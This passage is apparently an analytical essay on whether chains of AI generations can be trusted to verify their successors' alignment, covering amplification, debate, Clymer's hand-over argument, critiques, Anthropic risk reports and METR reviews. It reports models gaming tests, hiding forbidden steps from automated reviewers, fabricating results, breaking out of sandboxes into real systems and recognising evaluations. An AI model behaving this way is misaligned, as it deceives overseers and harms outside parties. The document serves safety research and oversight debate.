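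| 4. Early and late rounds are alike in whatever preserves alignment. | Training records, and trends across model sizes | Results from models that can recognise a test |
| 5. Small losses of alignment don't add up to a large one. | Chains of up to ten generations of small models | A measure precise enough to detect a small loss |
| 6. The intended use tolerates the failures that remain. | Isolation, resets and limits on what A[10] can do | An estimate of how often A[10] fails |

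The original induction states only the first three. The fourth and fifth are implicit in the words "for every n", and experiments on single rounds help least with these two. The sixth is new, and it means the others only have to keep failures rare instead of excluding them. But the sixth needs a failure rate, and no theorem about amplification provides one.

Another advantage of debate is that the reward is supposed to depend on a small question that a person can judge, however hard the original question is. By contrast, A[10] learns from a person working with copies of A[9], and possibly nobody can check what those copies say.

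A developer could combine the methods by using debates to check each distilled model's answers. This would add evidence for the third claim, but the debaters would probably come from the same series, so both might be misaligned. The developer would then rely on the reward for winning to make each debater expose the other, and would need an exploration guarantee to know that they weren't both holding back.

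## AI generations that assess their own successors

Iterated amplification keeps a person in every round, even if that person only splits up questions and combines the answers. In more recent versions of the inductive argument, people gradually leave the process, and each generation of AI systems does the research that should show whether the next one is safe. This would help a company whose models produce more research in a day than its staff can read in a year, but most of the evidence about A[10]'s safety would come from A[9].

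Joshua Clymer gave the clearest defence of this idea in a February 2025 post about how developers might safely "pass the buck" to AI. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case against it. Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving worked on both that paper and the earlier debate-based safety case.

### As safe as the people they replace

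In Clymer's terms, a developer has passed the buck once AI agents do most of its AI research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety. This could happen without anyone deciding that it should. He imagines agents that complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each worth four hours of work. A person may still have to press a button to approve the results, but wouldn't notice if the agents were faking them.

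Clymer compares the safety of handing over to AI agents with that of continued human oversight, because he thinks absolute safety would be hard to judge. To keep the comparison simple, he supposes that agents replace people one for one in the same organisation. Handing over is then safer if the agents are more trustworthy than those people and more capable at everything the job requires. Agents could do better than human overseers, who can leak secrets, collude with a misaligned system or stop paying attention to alarms.

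In this argument, an agent is aligned to the extent that it behaves safely throughout the job despite being able to do great harm, whatever its motives. This kind of alignment is easier to test than intent alignment, but only if an agent's behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour on the job.

The simplest way to justify trust would be to test the agents on work like the work they are about to do. If they behave safely and aren't faking, it would be odd for them to change when the real job starts. But the real job may amount to years of human effort, and tests of that length would be very expensive. Clymer therefore offers a bootstrapping argument, in which fairly basic tests cover the start of the job and the agents themselves make the tests harder as the work gets harder. It has two conditions:

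- At the start, the agents behave as safely as human researchers. This includes trying to stay safe, for example by questioning one another and looking for agents that only pretend to be aligned.
- The failures of any two agents are no more correlated than the failures of an agent and a human overseer.

The condition about correlation is needed because the agents might all be copies of one model. A single persuasive piece of philosophy could then change the values of every copy, leaving none to object. A human overseer might have noticed the idea spreading and stopped it. Agents can provide the same check only if they fail in different circumstances.

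If both conditions hold, the agents start out maintaining their safety as well as people would. The induction then runs over time:

- At time 0, the agents maintain their safety as well as people would.
- If they do so at time N, they also do so at time N + 1.

Clymer gives little separate support for the step from N to N + 1. He seems to reason that agents who are good at staying safe will also preserve whatever makes them good at it. But the step needs the condition about correlation to hold at every N, and he states it only for the start of the job. If each generation learns from data that the previous one produced, the agents may become more alike, and the step could fail even if every agent did its best.

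The comparison with people also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Suppose that continued human oversight would end in catastrophe 40% of the time and handing over would do so 35% of the time. By the argument's standard, people should then hand over. People also get worse at overseeing work as it gets harder, so the agents could keep matching them while both become unreliable. Clymer accepts that safety might collapse quickly on either path. His comparison also omits the option of pausing the development of more capable systems. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that A[9] is a better examiner of A[10] than a committee of people would be, not that anyone should use A[10].

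### A ball in a bowl

Clymer also has a reason to hope that the process is safe in absolute terms. He pictures alignment as a ball resting at the bottom of a bowl. Harder work or a more capable successor nudges the ball. After a small nudge it rolls back, because the agents find and repair what has gone wrong. A large nudge could knock it out of the bowl, so the agents should move to harder work gradually and leave themselves time for repairs.

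This is Christiano's hope that corrigible models will help to correct one another, and it depends on repair outpacing drift. Asked whether this happens in practice, Clymer answers "I don't know". He adds that the agents could investigate the question as well as human researchers could, so handing over to them would still improve safety. That is true if his conditions hold, but it only compares the agents with people and gives no reason to think that repair will outpace drift.

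He later considered the objection that he had only divided one dangerous leap into many small ones. He answered that the work put into oversight grows along with the systems' abilities, so no generation has to align something far beyond itself. A reader replied that this treats alignment as a single skill that carries over from one generation to the next, when it might instead consist of having learned to handle ten thousand special cases. Training an overseer not to make up answers is worthwhile, but it probably doesn't make that overseer much better at training its successor not to flatter. If the reader is right, each generation brings new alignment problems, and having aligned the previous one helps little in solving them.

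Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, develops the same idea, which it calls the "Basin of Good Deference". Agents are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Being willing to accept correction is not enough, because agents that mean well could still make a disastrous strategic choice. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but less sure how it works or how hard it is to reach.

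The Redwood version also considers speed. Rival developers may be pressing ahead, so the agents have to make repairs quickly as well as correctly. Staying in the basin could take negligible extra effort, or ten times the effort that goes into making the systems more capable. Redwood tentatively gives agents that start well a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over competitors. That estimate is a judgement, not based on measurements, and it assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming.

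Clymer also regards scheming in the first agents as the main problem people have to solve. A commenter on his post asked what developers should do when they detect it. Training the model until the signs disappear might only teach it to hide them, and developers couldn't easily tell the difference. Clymer suggested training against one detection tool and checking the result with another. This is reasonable as long as the tools can fail independently, but he agreed that it would take a lot of care and some paranoia.

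### Safe parts, again

In the same comments, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment research from bad could train an AI to produce the good kind. He imagined a foundation that holds a contest for essays on its mistakes, where the judges keep giving the prize to whoever says things are even less worrying than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on these verdicts would learn to be reassuring.

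Clymer answered with an illustration in which developers build an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky doing three months of work. Many of these simulations together do what he could do in six months, and they use the results to build a simulation that can do six months of work on its own. The next can work for a year, and eventually one can work for decades. Each simulation has to judge only a slightly more capable version of itself.

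This is iterated amplification with a different unit of work, and it drew the same objection that iterated amplification did in 2018. A commenter pointed out that some thinking has to happen in order, so more copies don't make it faster. The copies could work one after another, but each would have to pass everything it had learned to the next through a narrow channel. Splitting the work into trivially small pieces would avoid both problems, but the combined system wouldn't necessarily be safe even if every piece were. The commenter added that Ought, a research organisation, had tried roughly this experiment years earlier without success.

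Clymer replied that the scheme was probably very inefficient and he had chosen it because it was easy to describe. He expects developers to instead train agents mostly on tasks that a computer can grade automatically, with some human oversight at the end. Those agents would train smarter successors in much the same way, until some later generation found a better method.

That reply requires giving up the division of work among short-lived copies, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The bootstrapping argument is about a whole society of agents, while its conditions describe how individual agents behave and how their failures are related. The one-for-one swap gives the argument some protection, because human research groups are also made of mostly decent people and seldom turn into something that none of their members wanted. This is fairly good evidence about a group of fifty agents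 working at human speed, but much weaker evidence about thousands of agents working many times faster.

### Trusting the argument or the process behind it

Suppose that A[9] has done the equivalent of several years of research and concluded that A[10] is safe. Clymer distinguishes two reasons to believe this. The first is A[9]'s argument, which sets out the evidence and explains why A[10] is probably safe. People can rely on this argument only if they understand it. The second is how A[9] reached its conclusion. If it behaved throughout as honest human experts would have, its conclusion deserves as much trust as theirs would.

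People accept most of science because they trust the process that produced it, since few could check the proof of a theorem or the analysis of a drug trial. To judge the agents' process, Clymer would keep complete records of their work and have people read samples. A reader who thinks of an objection could search the records to see whether the agents considered it and what they said. Clymer would also train agents to imitate how good researchers change their minds, rather than to repeat what they currently believe.

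This is process evidence, like the development record of aircraft software, and it doesn't guarantee a right answer. Another commenter on Clymer's post imagined putting a kind, well-behaved musician in charge of the economy, who makes terrible decisions even though the kindness was never faked. Similarly, an agent could pass every test of good conduct and still be poor at the unfamiliar parts of alignment research.

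Clymer replied that developers would test for skill separately, which he expects to be fairly straightforward. They could interview the agents, watch them work, or hold back a year of published research from the training data and see whether the agents rediscover it. These tests work well where people know the right answer or will recognise it. For the rest of alignment research, the plan assumes that people can tell when it has been done well.

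### Wrong without anyone cheating

Bowkis and colleagues deny that assumption. They consider a series of agents in which Agent N, together with human researchers, works out how to align Agent N + 1. This work produces what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N + 1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. The assessment might be a safety case, a company's risk report or one person's judgement. To justify going ahead, it has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that about 99% of systems rated 99% safe would be safe.

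If Agent N + 1 will help to assess Agent N + 2, the assessment of Agent N + 1 must also estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent N + 2. Honesty alone is therefore not enough for the induction to hold. It could fail at a generation that contains no schemers, because nobody can tell which parts of that generation's research are right.

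The programme could fail because an agent sabotages it, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third possibility, in which every agent is honest and the assessment is convincing but wrong.

Their reason is that alignment research includes many tasks that lack a clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The lack of a standard is not a problem by itself, since people easily recognise a photograph of a bus even though it is hard to define what makes it one. It is much harder to decide what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large one. Experts can also share a mistake for decades, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

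Physics recovered because physicists could run more experiments, but the decisive experiment in alignment would give a powerful system a real chance to do serious harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a colleague of the critics, treats this as a reason alignment research could fall behind. Capabilities researchers can try an idea and see whether it works, but alignment researchers may have few tasks where they can safely do the same.

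Carlsmith was more hopeful about experimental alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He thinks it looks much like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that even routine experiments require many small judgements. An agent testing a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous result, and each choice affects what the experiment shows.

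An agent that learns from flawed human verdicts will reproduce the flaws without intending to deceive. Human research contains errors too, but the critics expect the agents' errors to be harder to find. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test could read. Reviewers will also be short of time because agents write so much, and later agents may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

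The critics see early signs in existing models. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. People can catch this cheating fairly easily because they know the task was impossible. Nobody will have that advantage when judging whether a body of research has shown Agent N + 1 to be safe.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

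An assessment can also be wrong when every piece of research behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N + 1 isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming very unlikely. But all ten might assume the persona selection model, the theory that training mostly refines characters learned from human text. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers fail together. The uncertainty stated in each paper may be correct, and the mistake is in combining the papers as if they were independent.

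A reviewer would probably notice that ten papers rely on the same theory. It is harder to notice that the agents who wrote them share a gap in their training data, or that the reviewers share a prejudice. Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the dependence either, because papers can be unrelated in pairs but related as a group. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help predict another, but knowing any two determines the third.

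The pattern can also change without warning. If Agent N + 1 is the first model able to interfere with its own training, all the papers that ruled this out become unreliable at the same time. One reader of the paper compared this to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated how defaults were correlated from years in which house prices only rose, and their models were reasonable until prices fell.

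An agent could pick out the few papers that matter most, so that people can study those closely. People would then have fewer connections to consider, but the assessment would depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

### Why splitting up the question isn't enough

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that amplification or debate can produce a reliable overall assessment, partly because some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Existing methods assume that a single person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Splitting a large question is still useful if the smaller ones are easier, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

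The other difficulty is combining the answers. In the road map example, the person adds two distances, and the total is right if the distances are. In a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities. Suppose ten copies of A[9] each read one paper and report that scheming is unlikely. The person can't combine the reports without knowing how far the papers' uncertainties overlap, and no copy can tell them, because each has read only one paper. The person could ask an eleventh copy to read all ten and estimate the overlap. But people judge this poorly too, so the person has no good way to check the estimate. Debate has a similar gap, because it normally breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument.

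Developers could instead train agents on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing better ones. The critics object that the agent learns only what the existing tests measure, which may not be honesty. They add that nobody can confirm the skill has carried over without being able to judge the new designs.

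Most of the proposed research needs a task that is hard for the overseer but has a known answer. Non-experts could oversee work that experts can mark, or agents could attempt research that people finished after the agents' training data ends. In one project, an agent would receive the notes and code from partway through a completed study and continue from there. Another would test how well agents forecast events that are related to one another. In a third, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would search for them with an agent's help.

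They also suggest having agents replace a large body of research with a handful of new results. A separate agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from these results alone, and its success would be the score. People could then read everything that mattered, but this wouldn't remove a mistake shared by the original papers. If those papers all depend on a false theory, the results that best predict their conclusions will probably depend on it too.

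### How far the two sides disagree

The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Bowkis and colleagues cite Clymer's plan as one of the models for the programme they criticise, and thank him for reviewing their paper. Both start from a first agent that isn't scheming, and both regard correlated failure as a serious threat to a chain of honest agents. Neither thinks people will be able to read everything the agents produce.

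Clymer and the critics differ mainly over the standard the agents have to meet. Clymer wants agents to do at least as well as human researchers, so a mistake that those researchers would also have made is no objection to handing over to the agents. The critics want a correct assessment, and they think human researchers could easily fail to produce one.

However, some of their points count against Clymer's argument on his own terms. Agents that share weights and training data may well break his condition about correlation. If training selects for errors that reviewers miss, the agents' research could also contain more hidden mistakes than human research of the same apparent quality. Researchers can measure how much more correlated AI systems are than human researchers, and how well these systems spot a flawed study.

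### What has come out since May 2026

One reader of the critics' paper thought it exaggerated the danger of overconfidence. The reader argued that people already know AI-generated research contains mistakes and will trust it less, so millions of AI papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human papers would. The result would be slow progress rather than false confidence. This is a fair point about individual papers, but it doesn't account for overlap between them. If people treat overlapping papers as independent, enough of them add up to near certainty, even when each is heavily discounted.

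In June 2026 Irving, Pfau and others announced a new research organisation, Resolution. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes its funding. The founders plan to automate much of their own research and check it against both mathematical theory and experiments, so that a mistake would go unnoticed only if both checks missed it. They warn that their proofs will cover simplified cases and will still need to be supplemented by experiments. They also say they aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if no AI system schemes.

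Pfau explains in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* why a second kind of test matters. Human science corrects itself largely because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. This would stop working across the whole field if one model, or a few closely related ones, did all the research.

Recent measurements suggest that correlated errors are a real problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a review from September 2026, reports on a panel of nine AI judges whose errors coincided so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns against treating a consensus of AI judges as a set of independent verdicts. According to research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), more capable models make more correlated errors. If that continues, Clymer's condition will get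 harder to meet with each generation, and his induction needs it to hold in every one.

Using models from different families may not reduce shared errors much. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models' errors coincided more often than they would if they were independent, by 10.3 percentage points for pairs with a common training lineage and 11.6 points for pairs without one.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives more encouraging results. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, so their blind spots differed substantially. But the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This gap is worrying because a safety assessment can mislead people simply by leaving out an experiment with unfavorable results. The study also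 didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging many things that weren't errors.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested judgements closer to those the critics have in mind. They took the designs of published machine learning experiments and changed about 2% of the text to introduce a flaw, such as an unfair comparison. A model then had to say whether the original or the altered design was sounder. It scored a point only if it chose correctly with the designs shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%.

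The benchmark leaves out the easiest pairs, and a check by human experts suggested that about 14% of the rest were invalid, so models are probably better at this than the score indicates. Their mistakes are more informative than the score. They tended to prefer a flawed design if it was more specific or closer to common practice. In one case, a model excused a small leak of information because the design openly disclosed it. Human reviewers find the same features reassuring, so they could easily miss these errors.

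Honest-looking mistakes also seem to be more common than fraud. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that papers by AI agents failed mostly because the text didn't match the work the agents had done, for example when it attached a real number to the wrong experiment. Checks for overt cheating almost never found any.

Automated research does much better when there is a reliable way to score its results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The three chose problems with established tests partly because the critics had warned about tasks that people can't judge. The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.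 These methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods, while each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it brought the model close to the released version's alignment scores on the ten problems. This is a small working example of one AI system aligning another, and it is good evidence that agents can do this part of the job. It provides little evidence about the part that worries critics, because people had already decided what to measure and how.

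Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code. The reviewer was also Opus 4.8, so it may have had trouble recognising the tricks the agents were most likely to try.

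## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and METR's reviews

AI companies already have to decide whether to use models whose alignment nobody can verify directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its reasoning in risk reports that cover both the models it sells and those it keeps for internal use. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and assesses their risks, has reviewed several of these reports.

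Earlier Claude models help to build later ones, although successive models aren't rounds of iterated amplification. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff were using Claude Opus 4.6 for coding and generating data. By August, according to SiliconANGLE, they were using a more capable unreleased model, known only as Model 2, to write software and generate training data for AI. Anthropic therefore faces a practical version of the A[10] problem, because it has to judge new models that earlier ones helped to make.

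### Why Anthropic trusted Opus 4.6

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The analysis concentrates on Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

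The main worry is that the model has a dangerous goal that it hides and pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic gives three reasons to think Opus 4.6 has no such goal. Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce one, an assessment of the model found no evidence of one, and the model very probably couldn't have hidden one from that assessment. Anthropic doesn't consider any of these reasons sufficient alone. It adds that Opus 4.6 is too limited at hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under the company's monitoring.

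Much of the evidence for these claims involves earlier models.

| Evidence | What Anthropic reported | Connection with earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Record in use | No significant warning signs of a hidden goal | The record is that of earlier models |
| Training | No training task scored above 18 out of 100 for encouraging power-seeking | Opus 4.5 gave the scores |
| Behavioural tests | Some overeager and deceptive acts, but no sign of a hidden goal | Anthropic compared the results with those of earlier models |
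| Interpretability | No evidence of a hidden goal in exploratory work | Limited work on Opus 4.5 added to Anthropic's confidence |
| Monitoring | No evidence of a hidden goal in early internal and pilot use | Continuity with past models is one basis for trusting automated monitors |
| Limits on capability | Unreliable on complex tasks, with little ability to reason out of sight | Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at doing suspicious side tasks unnoticed |

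The training scores come closest to the way iterated amplification is supposed to work. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 its training code and asked how likely each task was to encourage a model to seek power or change the wider world. Mathematics problems that used inoculation prompting scored highest. The inductive argument allows a trusted model A[n] to examine the training of its successor A[n+1] in this way, but the scores are only as reliable as Opus 4.5's honesty and judgement.

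Anthropic's researchers had also deliberately tried to make misaligned models. Small changes to normal training didn't readily produce a subtle or consistent hidden goal. In one study, they used heavy-handed training to give a model such a goal, then needed intensive further training to stop it from confessing. This is decent evidence that a slight mistake in training wouldn't produce a model that schemes competently. But the studies mostly used models weaker than Opus 4.6, and a weak model may confess because it is bad at hiding its goal.

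The behavioural tests found that Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task and sometimes made up results when a tool failed. Anthropic thought that eagerness to finish assigned work explained most of this misconduct. Vending-Bench 2, a test that wasn't meant to measure alignment, also revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic would not have expected from the main assessment.

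### The step from one model to the next

Anthropic's first claim covers "any model trained under our current standard practices in the near future". The claim resembles the inductive step because it applies to models that don't exist yet, but it is induction in the philosophers' sense, which means generalizing from observed cases.

Anthropic argues that a hidden goal in Opus 4.5 or any of its predecessors would probably have produced warning signs, because people had used those models widely, sometimes for important work. No such signs appeared. Anthropic considers the new model "sufficiently similar" to Opus 4.5, in both training and capabilities, to make a dangerous hidden goal very unlikely. It would find a drastic change in alignment between the two surprising, and thinks it would probably have caught a smaller one.

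Anthropic writes that "this is not a fully general form of argument" and that the argument can't show in advance that all future models will be safe. It applies only if people have used a previous model with similar training extensively without serious warning signs, and if that model wasn't dramatically less capable than the new one. Even then, the argument could fail because someone tampered with the training data, or because a misaligned model might be cautious enough to do nothing suspicious for months. Anthropic considers the second possibility very unlikely at current levels of capability, because it would expect some less careful model to have revealed the problem first.

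These conditions make the argument much more credible than a bare "for every n", but they also mean that someone has to make the argument again for each new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic's assessment was meant to apply to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic (2025) counted Opus 4.1 as inside that scope, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

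In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) again listed experience with prior models among its evidence. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) issued a corrected version with a similar restriction, explaining that some passages about future risk concerned only failures like those already found in Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks".

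Even if Opus 4.6 resembles Opus 4.5 and each later model resembles the one before it, the last model in a long series may have little in common with the first. The evidence for trusting the last model would then come mostly from its immediate predecessor's short record. In the refusal experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, every update was small, but the final model was still unsafe.

### A warning that nobody saw for seven months

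The argument from a clean record also depends on how likely Anthropic is to notice a problem. Suppose that aligned models always leave a clean record and that Anthropic would catch nine out of ten misaligned ones. A clean record is then ten times as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. If Anthropic would catch half of the misaligned models, it is only twice as likely.

Events in the summer of 2026 gave some reason to lower that detection rate. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed some transcripts, and that staff found a fourth incident in August while preparing material for METR. The fourth incident happened in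 January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

When Anthropic published its February report on Opus 4.6, the model had already gained access to outside systems without anyone at the company knowing. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had a hidden goal. All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner, which told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. But a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

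After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that such incidents were rare, although the reviewer was another Claude model and might have rated the same conduct as acceptable.

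Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in the system cards it publishes with new models. The problems had therefore persisted from one model to another, and knowing about them hadn't prevented harm.

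The process evidence had faults too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating for biological weapons risk from very low to low, after finding that it had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The company said the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists problems from the August report, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and putting a model's written reasoning under pressure from grading. The second problem matters because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that hides its motives.

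### The August report and METR's verdict

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed on July 15, mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents.

The argument now has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably can't do much that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Four supporting claims back this up:

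- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training of these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

None of the four supports "very unlikely" by itself, so the conclusion depends on how they combine. The first and last could both be wrong for the same reason, because a model that behaved well whenever it thought someone was watching could produce both a clean record and a clean assessment.

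Anthropic lists some of these weaknesses itself. It says that covert capabilities may be stronger, and models may recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also says that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would directly undermine the similarity argument. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can find errors in the reasoning but is hardly independent.

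Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

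Anthropic and METR therefore reached much the same rating but relied on the evidence about alignment to different degrees. This difference might not matter much for deciding whether to keep using Mythos 5 in July, but it is crucial for an induction, because every new round is meant to increase capability.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.2%. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but the second probability rises to 50%, the overall risk is 5%, which is 25 times as high even though alignment has not declined. This illustrates Armstrong's 2018 objection that a system that is safe because it is weak gives no reason to expect a safe successor.

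Limited capability can also help an induction by making examiners' findings about a model's motives more reliable, since a weak model may be unable to deceive them. A model they find to be aligned can then help examine its successor. Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't have hidden a dangerous goal is an argument of this kind. But the argument works only if the examination can establish alignment while the model is still weak, and METR concluded that the August report hadn't done so. In that case, the models' weakness keeps them safe for the moment but doesn't provide a trusted A[n] for the next round.

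### How long the limits will last

The limits of AI models are already getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread complicated instructions and choose poor measures of success.

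METR's (2026) September review of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. The main reason for thinking the models safe now depends partly on figures from Anthropic, which wants to use the models. Information from the developer may well be accurate, and it covers more than an outsider could test in that time.

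The limits may also disappear faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the increase to help from AI. If that continues, each model will have less time to build up the record of safe use that the similarity argument requires, unless Anthropic waits.

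METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) applies this to the July models. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations about future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic now partly agrees with METR, because it accepts that the threshold has been met, but not necessarily that the July models had already met it.

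### Tests that models recognise

Anthropic rated the risk from its next major model, Mythos 5.2, as low in November. Some of the evidence came from tests in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Anthropic weakened the sandbox and recorded how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

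The drop from 39% to 3.1% could be a large improvement. Anthropic had announced changes to its alignment and security practices in August, and a successful repair between the two models would produce a drop like this. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also mentioned suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

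The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model was behaving differently for the evaluators, because a model can consider the possibility without believing it, and may behave the same way whatever it believes.

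A model's suspicion that it is being tested greatly widens the range of explanations for a good score. Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios. If suspicion makes no difference, its rate of misconduct in real use might be about 3.1%. If it behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, all the misconduct came from the other 4% of scenarios, where its rate was about 78%. The two results alone can't distinguish these cases, because a test gives little evidence of alignment when aligned and misaligned models pass it alike.

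A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models had been told that nothing around them was real, which may have made breaking into other systems seem harmless. Someone who had watched those models only in a simulation might therefore have overestimated how destructive they would be when they believed their surroundings were real. That observer might also have underestimated the danger of a model that mistakes the real world for a simulation.

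A test by the AI Security Institute gives a partial check on this. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved where its actions had real effects, as well as in Anthropic's sandbox tests. Comparing Mythos 5.2's test results with its conduct in ordinary use would be much more informative than another low score in a sandbox.

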